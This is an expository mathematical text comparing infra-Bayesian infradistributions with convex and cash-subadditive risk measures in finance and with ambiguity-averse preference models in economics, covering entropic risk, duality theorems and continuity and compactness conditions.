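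The other conditions on an infradistribution are easy to meet. Setting f = 0 in the formula for h gives h(0) = inf α(μ), so h(0) = 0 means that the smallest penalty is zero. If a convex risk measure has another value at 0, adding a constant to all its penalties makes that value 0. Cash-additivity then gives h(1) = 1. h is also Lipschitz continuous with constant 1. If d is the largest gap between f and g, then f ≤ g + d, so h(f) ≤ h(g) + d, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. The compact almost-support condition always holds when X is finite.

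On a finite set of outcomes, the cash-additive infradistributions are exactly the convex risk measures with ρ(0) = 0, with the sign changed. Some finance papers use the infra-Bayesian sign. For example, *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2018) uses "concave monetary utility functions", which satisfy the same axioms as h and have the same formula.

The modified urn from the first section shows how the set form handles penalties that aren't the smallest possible. In that urn, the distribution with p = 1/3 had offset 0 and the one with p = 0 had offset 0.1. One penalty function that represents h takes these values at the two distributions and is infinite everywhere else. But H is convex, so it also contains the average of the two pairs, which has p = 1/6 and offset 0.05. The smallest penalty is 0.1 − 0.3p for p between 0 and 1/3 and infinite elsewhere, and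 its graph is the set of minimal points.

Föllmer and Schied consider the general case in which a regulator uses the highest risk given by any of several convex risk measures. The result can be represented by giving each distribution the smallest penalty that any of the measures assigns it, though this penalty function may not be the minimal one. Kosoy and Appel's infimum of two infradistributions is the same operation. In their set form, taking the convex hull adds any points needed to obtain the minimal penalty function.

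*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2007) gives a description that fits both a penalty that makes a model less credible and an offset that guarantees the agent a payoff. An imaginary opponent, Nature, picks the distribution to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. If the agent receives the amount Nature loses, the penalty is the offset.

### The entropic risk measure

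The best-known penalty that takes values between 0 and infinity is relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution μ is from a reference measure ν. On a finite X it is

R(μ, ν) = the sum over outcomes x of μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ν(x)),

and it is infinite if μ gives positive probability to an outcome that ν rules out. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when μ = ν. With α(μ) = R(μ, ν), the infimum has a closed form:

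h(f) = −ln ν(e^(−f)).

To see this, let μ* be the distribution whose probabilities are proportional to ν(x)e^(−f(x)). Writing out the logarithms gives

μ(f) + R(μ, ν) = R(μ, μ*) − ln ν(e^(−f)).

Only the first term on the right depends on μ, and its minimum is 0, at μ = μ*. The worst-case distribution is therefore μ*, which is the reference measure with probability shifted towards low payoffs.

Take a fair coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Let q be the probability of heads under μ. The quantity to minimise is

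q + q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q)).

Its derivative is zero when q/(1 − q) = e^(−1), so q ≈ 0.269. The expected payoff is then 0.269, the penalty is about 0.111, and their sum is h(f) = −ln((1 + e^(−1))/2) ≈ 0.380, compared with an ordinary expectation of 0.5. Lowering q below 0.269 would reduce the expected payoff further, but the penalty would rise by more.

The worst-case distribution changes with the size of the prize.

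| Prize on heads | Worst-case probability of heads | Penalty | Value h | Value per unit of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.328 | 0.566 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

For a small prize, the value is close to the ordinary expectation. As the prize grows, the value approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693 but never exceeds it, because the distribution that makes tails certain has a penalty of ln 2 and gives every prize an expected payoff of 0. If heads costs the owner money instead, a loss of 1 needs capital of 0.620 and a loss of 10 needs 9.307, which is about 50% more per unit. Föllmer and Schied wanted this behaviour for large positions.

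We can plot the coin's a-measures with q on the horizontal axis and the offset b on the vertical axis. H is the region on or above a curve that touches zero at q = 1/2 and rises to ln 2 at both ends. For a prize s, the lines on which sq + b is constant have slope −s, and the value h is the constant for the lowest line that touches H. As s grows, the lines get steeper and the lowest one touches the curve further left. For a crisp infradistribution, the region has a flat bottom and vertical sides, so the lowest line touches it at the same corner for every positive prize and the value is proportional to s.

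Relative entropy also follows from a simple rule for accepting positions. Suppose a regulator accepts f whenever the expected value of e^(−f) under ν is at most 1. Föllmer and Schied show that the smallest penalty for this rule is R(μ, ν). In the coin example, a loss of L on one side contributes e^L/2 to that expected value, so an acceptable position must lose less than ln 2 on either side, and ln 2 is the penalty for the distribution that makes one side certain.

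Expected shortfall and the entropic measure belong to the same family. Föllmer and colleagues consider penalties that are the average, under the reference measure, of a convex function of the density of μ. The function x ln x gives the entropic measure. A function that is 0 up to the cap 1/λ and infinite beyond it gives expected shortfall at level λ. The entropic measure replaces expected shortfall's strict limit on the density with a gradual penalty.

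### Variational preferences

Economists reached the same formula from axioms about choice. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised the people who rank each payoff f by

V(f) = min over μ of [μ(u(f)) + α(μ)],

where u is a utility function. They call α an index of ambiguity attitudes. If α takes only the values 0 and infinity, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, known as the maxmin rule.

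The axiom that separates the two rules concerns mixtures with a sure thing. In this framework, people choose between acts, and an act gives them a lottery with known odds in each outcome. Mixing two acts averages their utilities outcome by outcome. Suppose a person prefers a mixture of f and a sure prize to the same mixture of g and that prize. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, set out the two versions of the axiom:

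- **Weak certainty independence**, which variational preferences satisfy. The preference survives if another sure prize replaces the first, at the same weight.
- **Certainty independence**, which Gilboa and Schmeidler assume. The preference also survives if the weight changes.

Replacing the sure prize with another adds the same constant to the utility of both mixtures, which can't change their ranking if the functional is cash-additive. Changing the weight on the sure prize also rescales the utilities, so the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the functional is also positively homogeneous. Föllmer and colleagues show that certainty independence holds if and only if the functional is coherent.

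The entropic rule with the fair coin as its reference measure violates the stronger axiom. A bet that pays 10 units of utility on heads and 0 on tails has the value 0.693, so the person prefers a sure 1. Mixing each option with a sure 0, with a weight of 1/10 on the original option, turns the bet into a payoff of 1 on heads, worth 0.380, and the sure 1 into a sure 0.1. The person now prefers the bet. Using a sure 5 instead of the sure 0 would add 4.5 to the values of both mixed options and leave their ranking unchanged, as the weak axiom requires. A maxmin rule would divide both original values by 10, so the ranking could not reverse.

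The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used the entropic case in macroeconomics to model decision makers who have a best guess ν but don't fully trust it. Their penalty is θR(μ, ν), where a larger θ means more trust in the guess. In the coin example θ is 1. As θ goes to infinity, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility under ν. Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any behaviourally meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy from the other penalties. Strzalecki found that three of Savage's postulates do. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, the choice between two acts that agree outside some event doesn't depend on what they give outside it.

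In economics, Maccheroni and colleagues proved that preferences determine the penalty uniquely if utility is unbounded. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that if utility is bounded, a range of penalties generally represents the same preferences. The range has a smallest and a largest penalty, and it includes every convex, lower semicontinuous function between them.

Kosoy and Appel's original definition allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1, and on those payoffs a crisp infradistribution can be indistinguishable from one that isn't crisp. Consider again the distribution ν that gives red probability 1/2 and each of the other colours 1/4, which is not in the Ellsberg urn's set. Adding ν to that set with an offset of 1/6 leaves the worst-case value of every payoff between 0 and 1 unchanged. For a bet of 1 on black or yellow, for example, ν gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, the same as the urn. If the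 prize is 2, ν gives 1 + 1/6 = 7/6 and the urn gives 4/3, so adding ν lowers the value. Kosoy and Appel widened the definition mainly because several operations on infradistributions then work better, and the change also makes the offsets of the minimal points unique.

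## Which infradistributions fall outside standard risk measures?

Convex risk measures cover only the cash-additive infradistributions, whose minimal points all have total mass λ = 1. The other infradistributions matter because updating on evidence usually produces them, even when the original infradistribution is crisp. Economists and mathematicians in finance have studied objects closely related to several of them, using weaker axioms than the standard ones.

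Let X be finite. Normalisation requires every member of the set to satisfy λ + b ≥ 1, where λ is its mass and b is its offset. A measure with mass below 1 must therefore have an offset of at least 1 − λ, and a measure with offset 0 must have a mass of at least 1. Kosoy and Appel name three classes.

| Class | Minimal points | Equivalent condition on h |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c for c ≥ 0 |
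| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + ah(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 |
| Homogeneous | b = 0, so λ ≥ 1 | h(af) = ah(f) for a ≥ 0 |

All cohomogeneous infradistributions are 1-Lipschitz because offsets can't be negative. An infradistribution that is both homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz has λ = 1 and b = 0 at every minimal point, so it is crisp.

### Mass at most one: uncertain discounting

Cash-additivity assumes that the capital and the position are in the same unit. But a bank sets capital aside today, and the position pays out later. The usual remedy is to discount the position first, which assumes that discounting adds no risk of its own. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, drop this assumption. Their risk measure R takes the future payoff and gives the capital in today's money. It is monotone and convex, and in place of cash-additivity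 it satisfies

R(f + c) ≥ R(f) − c for every c ≥ 0.

Unless interest rates are negative, an extra unit of cash at the later date is worth at most one unit today, so it lowers today's requirement by at most one unit. With h = −R, the axiom becomes the 1-Lipschitz condition in the table.

The worst-case formula also matches the one for infradistributions. El Karoui and Ravanelli prove that R(f) is the supremum of m(−f) − α(m) over measures m of mass at most one, so h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + α(m). They write each m as a probability distribution times a constant between 0 and 1. This constant, which they interpret as a discount factor, is the λ of an a-measure.

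Their proof adds one outcome to X, in which the other party to the contract defaults. A position on the larger space is a pair (f, x), where x is the payment on default. Define

ĥ(f, x) = h(f − x) + x.

Adding c to both f and x adds c to the value, so ĥ is cash-additive. It is also monotone in x, because the new axiom ensures that raising x by c lowers h(f − x) by at most c. The theorem for convex risk measures therefore applies to ĥ and gives probability distributions on the larger space. The mass missing from m is the probability of default, and the payoff in default is zero when x = 0.

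The two theories normalise differently. El Karoui and Ravanelli call R normalised if R(0) = 0, but an infradistribution also needs h(1) = 1. If h is 1-Lipschitz, these conditions imply that h(c) = c for every sure amount c ≤ 1, so only sure amounts above 1 can be discounted. Between 0 and 1, h(c) must rise at exactly the same rate as c, because it can't rise faster and has to get from 0 to 1. Below 0, concavity makes h(c) rise at least as fast as c, and the Lipschitz condition again prevents it from rising faster.

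Their main example breaks this condition. A regulator knows only that the discount factor lies between, say, 0.8 and 1, and assumes the worst. The regulator therefore multiplies gains by 0.8 and leaves losses undiscounted, so h(1) = 0.8 and h(−1) = −1. If the regulator takes the ordinary expectation of the discounted payoff, the measures have masses from 0.8 to 1 and zero offsets. Dividing h by 0.8 restores h(1) = 1 and leaves the ranking of payoffs unchanged, but the masses now run from 1 to 1.25, so the homogeneous infradistribution is no longer 1-Lipschitz. A learner that only has to choose between payoffs can rescale in this way, but a regulator can't, because R is an amount of money.

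Rescaling doesn't always work. Another of their examples is the price of a put option that covers a firm's losses below zero, which Robert Jarrow proposed as a measure of insolvency risk. With a gross interest rate r ≥ 1 and a reference measure ν,

R(f) = ν(max(−f, 0))/r.

A sure gain has no losses, so h(1) = h(0) = 0, and no multiple of h assigns the value 1 to the payoff 1.

### Cohomogeneous infradistributions: measuring payoffs from 1

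The put option does correspond to an infradistribution if we measure payoffs from 1 instead of 0. Let h be cohomogeneous, so that each minimal point has offset b = 1 − λ, and define R(f) = 1 − h(1 + f). Then

R(f) = 1 − min[m(1 + f) + 1 − λ] = max m(−f),

because m(1) = λ. The penalties have disappeared, which makes R positively homogeneous, and El Karoui and Ravanelli call such a cash-subadditive measure coherent. The condition h(0) = 0 becomes R(−1) = 1, meaning that a sure debt of 1 needs capital of 1. The argument also works in reverse. Cohomogeneous infradistributions are therefore exactly the coherent cash-subadditive risk measures with R(−1) = 1, after a shift of the payoffs by 1.

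For the put option this requires r = 1. The corresponding infradistribution is

h(f) = 1 − ν(max(1 − f, 0)) = ν(min(f, 1)),

the expected payoff when everything above 1 is cut off.

The value m(f) + 1 − λ is an ordinary expectation in which the extra outcome from the proof has probability 1 − λ and value 1. Kosoy and Appel describe 1 − λ as the probability that the experiment never starts and the agent receives the best payoff anyway. In El Karoui and Ravanelli's version, 1 − λ is the probability of a default that pays 0.

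A bet that pays 1 if an event E happens has the value 1 − max λμ(not E) under a cohomogeneous infradistribution. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) uses the same maximum to compare the likelihoods of events. It gives each distribution a weight, in place of the mass λ, and takes the largest weighted probability that E does not happen. An event ranks as more likely when this number is smaller.

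Some infra-Bayesian work now starts from these measures. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents "contributions" and "supracontributions" as the basic objects beyond the crisp case. Contributions are measures of mass at most one, and a supracontribution is a closed convex set of them that contains every measure smaller than one of its members. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses them for decision problems in which another party predicts the agent's choice. The agent evaluates a loss by its largest expected value over the set. If the loss is 1 − f, this value is the largest m(1 − f) over contributions m in the set, which equals 1 − h(f) for a cohomogeneous h. Including the smaller measures does not change this value when losses are nonnegative. Apart from normalisation, a supracontribution is therefore a coherent cash-subadditive risk measure.

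### Mass at least one: confidence in each model

Homogeneous infradistributions have their nearest relative in the economics of choice. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, describe a person who trusts some probability distributions more than others. A confidence function κ gives each distribution μ a number between 0 and 1, with confidence 1 for at least one of them. The person ignores distributions whose confidence is below a threshold κ₀ > 0 and ranks payoffs by

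J(f) = min over the remaining μ of μ(u(f))/κ(μ),

where u is a utility function. Dividing by a small κ(μ) raises the expected utility, so a doubtful model determines the result only if its expectation is very low. A penalty has a similar effect by addition.

In terms of utility, J is the worst case over the measures μ/κ(μ), which have zero offsets and masses from 1 to 1/κ₀. The sure payoff 1 has value 1 because of the distribution with confidence 1, so this time the normalisation agrees.

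Chateauneuf and Faro apply the rule to Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Let p again be the probability of black. They set κ = 9p(2/3 − p), which is 1 at p = 1/3 and falls to 0 at both ends. With a threshold of 0.5, the bets have these values:

| Bet | Worst case without confidence weights | Worst case with confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0.195 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 0.622 |
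| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The typical preferences survive, but the person is much less pessimistic about the two bets with unknown odds.

Two of their axioms separate this rule from the maxmin rule. One requires that indifference between two acts survive when the person mixes both with the worst possible consequence, and this gives homogeneity. The other allows a sure prize to be worth more in combination with an uncertain act than in combination with an equally good sure one, up to a fixed bound. Take a coin and give confidence 1 to the fair distribution and 1/2 to certain heads, so that

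h(f) = min((f(H) + f(T))/2, 2f(H)).

A payoff of 1 on heads and 4 on tails has a value of 2, the same as a sure payoff of 2. The average of these two payoffs is 1.5 on heads and 3 on tails, and it has a value of 2.25. Under a maxmin rule, if the first two payoffs had the same value, their average would have that value too.

The mismatch is in the treatment of losses. Chateauneuf and Faro assume a worst consequence with utility 0, so utilities are never negative. An infradistribution on all bounded payoffs must also assign values to losses, and a mass above 1 magnifies them. In the coin example, a sure loss of 1 has the value −2. Chateauneuf and Faro suggest an extension that would multiply losses by the confidence instead of dividing by it, which would shrink the losses under doubtful models. The resulting functional need not be concave. In the coin example, if tails pays 4, payoffs of −1,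 0 and 1 on heads would give values of −0.5, 0 and 2. Concavity would require the middle value to be at least 0.75, the average of the other two.

Confidence functions also contain less information than a set of measures. After rescaling, the set in the uncertain discounting example contained the reference distribution scaled to every total mass from 1 to 1.25. For nonnegative payoffs, only the smallest mass matters, and a confidence of 1 describes it. For losses, the largest mass matters, and a single confidence value can't specify both masses.

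Different confidence functions can represent the same preferences. Chateauneuf and Faro consider a maxmin person who puts the probability of the first of two states between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest confidence function consistent with this behaviour gives the distribution (0.2, 0.8) a confidence of 0.5. Dividing the distribution by its confidence gives the measure (0.4, 1.6), whose weights are at least as large as those of (0.4, 0.6), which is already in the person's set. Adding this measure can therefore lower a value only if the payoff in the second state is negative.

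*Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) lets the set of confidence functions grow with the level of utility. Doubling a payoff can then more than double its value. This cannot happen with an infradistribution h, because concavity and h(0) = 0 imply h(2f) ≤ 2h(f).

### Infradistributions as fuzzy sets

Chateauneuf and Faro call a confidence function a fuzzy set of distributions, because a distribution can belong to it to a degree between 0 and 1. Kosoy interprets infradistributions similarly. A crisp infradistribution guarantees an expected payoff of h(f) whenever the true distribution lies in its set. For other infradistributions, the guaranteed amount depends on which distribution is true.

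The duality gives the amount. If (λμ, b) is in H and λ > 0, then λμ(f) + b ≥ h(f), so

μ(f) ≥ (h(f) − b)/λ.

Kosoy limits the interpretation to three classes, in which a single number can serve as the degree of membership.

| Class | Degree of membership of μ | Guaranteed expected payoff if μ is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-additive | Falls as b rises | h(f) − b |
| Homogeneous | 1/λ | h(f)/λ |
| Cohomogeneous | λ | 1 − (1 − h(f))/λ |

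For a payoff with h(f) = 0.8 and a distribution with membership 1/2, a homogeneous infradistribution halves the gain over 0 and guarantees 0.4, while a cohomogeneous one doubles the shortfall from 1 and guarantees 0.6. In a general infradistribution, λ and b can vary independently, so a single degree of membership can't capture both.

### The general duality

Representation theorems for convex functionals cover the general case as well. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015), in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, begin with a functional φ that is increasing and convex but need not be cash-additive. If φ is finite everywhere and X is finite, their starting formula is

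φ(f) = max over m of [m(f) − φ*(m)], where φ*(m) = sup over f of [m(f) − φ(f)],

and m can be any nonnegative measure of finite mass.

To apply it to an infradistribution, set φ(f) = −h(−f). The two minus signs keep the functional increasing and turn concavity into convexity. Writing −f for f in the formula for the conjugate φ* gives

φ*(m) = sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)],

which is the smallest offset that m can have in H. The set H is therefore the region on or above the graph of φ*:

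H = {(m, b) : b ≥ φ*(m)}.

The maximum formula for φ becomes h(f) = min over m of [m(f) + φ*(m)]. When X is finite, Kosoy and Appel's duality is this theorem with a change of sign.

The proof by Cheridito and colleagues resembles the tangent-plane argument for convex risk measures, but without cash-additivity the weights need not add up to 1.

The theorem doesn't require normalisation. In terms of the conjugate, h(0) = 0 means the smallest value of φ* is 0, and h(1) = 1 means the smallest value of λ + φ*(m) is 1. If h(1) > h(0), we can make h satisfy both conditions by subtracting h(0) and dividing by h(1) − h(0). Kosoy and Appel normalise this way after an update.

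The theorem doesn't require Lipschitz continuity either, and rescaling can't supply that. Consider expected exponential utility, rescaled so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1:

h(f) = (1 − ν(e^(−f)))/(1 − e^(−1)).

It is monotone and concave, so the general duality applies. But when all payoffs are near −10, raising them by a small amount raises h by about 35,000 times that amount, and the factor keeps growing as payoffs fall. The measures have no upper limit on their mass, and h is not an infradistribution on all bounded payoffs. (The entropic risk measure avoids this by taking a logarithm of ν(e^(−f)), which makes it cash-additive.)

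The general class also contains infradistributions unlike either the 1-Lipschitz or the homogeneous ones. Fix a distribution μ and let

h(f) = min(2μ(f), μ(f)/2 + 1/2).

This h combines mass 2 at offset 0 with mass 1/2 at offset 1/2. It is normalised, but it gives a sure payoff of 1/3 the value 2/3, whereas a worst case over probability distributions can never exceed the payoff's maximum.

### Payoffs between 0 and 1

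The exponential example is not a problem if payoffs stay between 0 and 1, because the factor then lies between 0.58 and 1.58. Kosoy and Appel's original definition covered only payoffs in this range. The restriction suits a bounded utility function, but it complicates the set form by making some a-measures redundant, such as the one added earlier to the Ellsberg urn's set.

Take a fair coin and compare

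h₁(f) = (f(H) + f(T))/2

with

h₂(f) = min(h₁(f), f(T)/2 + 1/2).

The second term in h₂ comes from an a-measure with weight 1/2 on tails, none on heads, and offset 1/2. Subtracting h₁(f) from this term leaves (1 − f(H))/2, which is nonnegative whenever f(H) ≤ 1. So h₁ and h₂ agree on every payoff between 0 and 1. At the constant payoff 2, h₁ gives 2, but h₂ gives 1.5 because it caps the payoff on heads at 1. On all payoffs, h₁ is crisp and h₂ is only cohomogeneous.

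The original definition has to treat the two as the same infradistribution, so the set for h₁ must include the extra a-measure. Adding a pair with weight −1/2 on heads and offset 1/2 to the fair coin produces it. A larger offset alone isn't enough, because the weight on heads has to fall from 1/2 to 0. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow signed measures, which can have negative weights, and require the offset to be at least the total absolute value of the negative weights. Such a pair, which they call an sa-measure, gives every payoff between 0 and 1 a nonnegative value, because even the worst payoff, which is 1 where the weights are negative and 0 elsewhere, loses no more than the offset adds.

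In this version, a set is upper complete if adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member. A member is minimal if it can't be obtained from a different member this way, and the definition requires every minimal point to be an a-measure, which has no negative weights. The extra a-measure in h₂ is the fair coin plus an sa-measure, so it isn't minimal. If payoffs can be any size, the only pairs that never lower a value have m = 0 and b ≥ 0, and signed measures are no longer needed.

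On all bounded payoffs, h is cash-additive if h(c) = c for every constant c, but under the restriction this condition is no longer enough. For example, h₃(f) = min(h₁(f), 0.8f(T) + 0.2) satisfies h₃(c) = c for every constant c between 0 and 1. But it assigns 0.2 to a payoff of 0.5 on heads and 0 on tails, and adding a sure 0.5 raises the value only to 0.6, not the 0.7 that cash-additivity requires.

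*Niveloids and their extensions* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) treats a version of this problem from finance. An observer knows a regulator's requirements for only some positions and wants to know whether some monotone, cash-additive measure on all positions fits them. Such functionals are called niveloids, and the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an extension to exist.

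One necessary condition is easy to derive. Since f ≤ g + max(f − g), any extension must satisfy

h(f) − h(g) ≤ max(f − g)

for all payoffs f and g whose values are known. If this holds, one extension is

k(f) = sup over known g of [h(g) + min(f − g)].

This k is monotone and cash-additive, and the condition ensures that it agrees with h on the known payoffs. It is also concave if h is concave and the known payoffs form a convex set, as the payoffs between 0 and 1 do. The functional h₃ does not satisfy the condition, so no cash-additive infradistribution agrees with it on those payoffs. The functional h₂ satisfies the condition because it agrees with h₁ on those payoffs.

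Even a cash-additive extension need not be unique. The formula for k gives the smallest cash-additive extension of h₁'s values on payoffs between 0 and 1. This extension assigns 0.5 to a payoff of 3 on heads and 0 on tails, while h₁ assigns it 1.5. Kosoy and Appel's standard method extends an infradistribution from payoffs between 0 and 1 by taking the largest extension that meets their conditions, which here is h₁.

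## Do the continuity and compactness conditions agree?

On a finite set of outcomes, cash-additive infradistributions and convex risk measures with ρ(0) = 0 differ only in sign. On an infinite set, both theories need an extra condition to exclude functionals that no ordinary probability distribution can represent. The two conditions are equivalent for crisp infradistributions. When penalties are allowed, Kosoy and Appel's condition is stricter than the one in finance and excludes the entropic risk measure on the natural numbers. A later revision by Appel removes this difference.

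### Probability that escapes to infinity

Ordinary probability distributions are countably additive, meaning that the probability of the union of a sequence of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, even when the sequence is infinite. The Hahn–Banach argument behind the representation theorem guarantees this only for finitely many events.

Let X be the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, … and define

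h(f) = lim inf f(n) as n → ∞,

the lowest limit of any subsequence of f(1), f(2), …. This h is monotone, concave, cash-additive and positively homogeneous, so it passes every test for a crisp infradistribution on a finite set. Suppose some distribution μ satisfied μ(f) ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. The bet that pays 1 on all numbers above n has the value 1, so μ would have to give the numbers up to n probability 0. Since this holds for every n, countable additivity would make the total probability 0. No distribution qualifies. Hahn–Banach does produce linear functionals here, but they correspond to finitely additive measures that give every finite set probability 0 and the whole space probability 1.

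A milder problem occurs with the worst case over all outcomes, h(f) = inf f(n). This is the infimum of the expected payoff over all countably additive distributions on the natural numbers, so it has a countably additive representation. But for the payoff f(n) = 1/n the infimum is 0, and none of these distributions attains it because the expected payoff is always positive. Cheridito and colleagues show that a finitely additive measure can attain the infimum in such a case only if it gives every finite set probability 0.

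### The Fatou and Lebesgue properties

Two continuity conditions separate these cases. For an upper expectation E they are:

- **Continuity from below.** If payoffs f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … rise pointwise to f, then E[fₙ] rises to E[f].
- **Continuity from above.** If payoffs f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … fall pointwise to f, then E[fₙ] falls to E[f].

The directions swap for the lower expectation h(f) = −E[−f], so E is continuous from above exactly when h is continuous along increasing sequences. In finance, the first condition is closely tied to the Fatou property and the second to the Lebesgue property.

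Every supremum of countably additive expectations is continuous from below, because each expectation is, and every infimum of them is likewise continuous from above. The lim inf functional h isn't continuous from above, because the bets that pay 1 above n fall to the zero payoff as n grows, but h gives each of them the value 1. The infimum is continuous from above but not from below, because the bets that pay 1 on the numbers up to n rise to a sure payment of 1, while their worst-case value stays at 0.

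Continuity from above is enough to guarantee ordinary distributions, by the Daniell–Stone theorem. According to this theorem, a positive linear functional ℓ is an expectation under a countably additive measure if ℓ(fₙ) falls to 0 whenever the payoffs fₙ fall pointwise to 0. If E is sublinear and continuous from above, every dominated ℓ meets this condition, since

0 ≤ ℓ(fₙ) ≤ E[fₙ] → 0.

All the linear functionals from the Hahn–Banach argument are then expectations under ordinary distributions, and for each payoff, one of them attains the worst case. Cheridito and colleagues extend the theorem to convex functionals. Continuity from above implies a formula with a maximum over countably additive measures, which implies a formula with a supremum, which implies continuity from below. All four properties are equivalent for a linear functional, but the chain can't be reversed in general, and the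 infimum is a counterexample.

Much of the finance literature fixes a reference measure and ignores differences between payoffs on events of probability 0. Nendel (2022) recalls in *Lower Semicontinuity of Monotone Functionals in the Mixed Topology on C_b* that, in this setting, continuity from below is equivalent to a countably additive representation for convex risk measures. Continuity from below holds automatically for those that depend only on the payoff's probability distribution, such as expected shortfall, if the reference measure has no atoms (events of positive probability that can't be split into two events of positive probability).

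Without a reference measure, continuity from below no longer suffices for all bounded measurable payoffs. Delbaen's *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1. It uses meagre sets, which are countable unions of sets whose closures contain no interval. Delbaen's functional is the worst-case payoff ignoring meagre sets, and it has the Fatou property. But every distribution on the interval gives some meagre set probability 1. A bet that pays 0 on that set and 1 elsewhere has expected value 0 under the distribution, but the functional assigns it 1. So no countably additive distribution can belong to a representing set.

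Continuity from above has the opposite drawback on measurable payoffs. Nendel points out that it already implies that a reference measure exists. The set of all distributions on the interval has no reference measure, because one would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many points. The set's upper expectation is the supremum of the payoff, and it isn't continuous from above: it stays at 1 for the bets on the open intervals from 0 to 1/n, although these bets fall pointwise to 0.

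Restricting payoffs to continuous functions avoids both problems. On continuous payoffs, Delbaen's functional is the minimum, and the set of all distributions represents it. The supremum is continuous from above because, by Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease pointwise to 0 on a compact space do so uniformly. Kosoy and Appel made the same restriction. Allowing measurable payoffs would have let a learner update on any measurable event, but the set form would have needed finitely additive measures.

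### Continuous payoffs on a Polish space

Delbaen proved that continuity from below guarantees a countably additive representation for coherent risk measures of bounded continuous payoffs on a Polish space, a question Xinpeng Li had asked him in 2014. He proved the same for convex risk measures, whose representation includes a penalty.

The proof places X inside a compact space by adding suitable points at infinity. On the larger space, the functional is a worst case over countably additive distributions, but some of them may put probability on the added points. Delbaen shows that leaving out those distributions does not change any worst-case value.

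In the coherent case, let M be a compact region of added points. Suppose that leaving out the distributions that give M probability ε or more changes a value. Then some payoff f is unacceptable even though its expected value is nonnegative under every remaining distribution. We add to f a bonus that stays large on M while shrinking towards 0 at every point of X. The sum is acceptable because every distribution we left out gives M probability at least ε, so the bonus raises the expected value enough. As the bonus shrinks on X, the payoffs fall to f, so f is acceptable by continuity, which is a contradiction. We then use the Baire category theorem to handle all the regions and all values of ε together.

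Nendel's version doesn't assume cash-additivity. A convex monotone functional on bounded continuous payoffs has a penalty formula with countably additive measures of any finite mass if and only if it is continuous from below. After the change of sign, a monotone concave h with h(0) = 0 is therefore a worst case over a-measures if and only if it is continuous along decreasing sequences of payoffs.

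### Continuity from above means compactness

The stronger condition, continuity from above, restricts the size of the set of distributions. A sequence of distributions μₙ converges weakly to μ if μₙ(f) converges to μ(f) for every bounded continuous f. A set of distributions is relatively compact if every sequence in it has a weakly convergent subsequence. By Prohorov's theorem, a set of distributions on a Polish space is relatively compact exactly when it is tight, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a single compact set C of outcomes such that every distribution in the set assigns probability below ε to the outcomes outside C.

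*Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* (Denis, Hu and Peng, 2008) proves that an upper expectation on bounded continuous payoffs is continuous from above at 0 if and only if its set of distributions is relatively compact. Continuity from above at 0 implies continuity from above at every other payoff, because subadditivity gives E[fₙ] − E[f] ≤ E[fₙ − f].

To see why tightness is enough, let continuous payoffs fₙ fall pointwise to 0 and choose C for some ε. Then

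E[fₙ] ≤ max of fₙ on C + ε · sup f₁.

The first term goes to 0 by Dini's theorem, and ε can be as small as we like. The converse is easiest to see on the natural numbers. As n grows, the bet that pays 1 on numbers above n and 0 otherwise decreases to 0, so by continuity from above its upper expectation also goes to 0. This upper expectation is the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the numbers above n, so for large n the finite set of numbers up to n is the compact set we need. On a general Polish space, Denis and colleagues build C from finite collections of smaller and smaller balls.

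Compactness controls only bounded payoffs. In one of their examples, the distribution Pₙ gives the number n probability 1/n and the number 1 the rest. These distributions converge to the distribution that gives 1 with certainty, so the set is relatively compact. But for the unbounded payoff f(n) = n, the outcome n contributes n · (1/n) = 1 to the expected value under Pₙ, however large n is. For f(n) = n², the upper expectation is infinite. Delbaen shows that if a coherent risk measure is finite for every continuous payoff, including unbounded ones, then a single compact set has probability 1 under all of the measure's distributions.

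The main application in Peng's theory is G-expectation, an upper expectation for random continuous paths whose volatility is known only to lie in some range. Different volatilities give distributions concentrated on disjoint sets of paths, so no single reference measure dominates them all. Denis and colleagues used stochastic control theory to find a weakly compact set of distributions that represents G-expectation.

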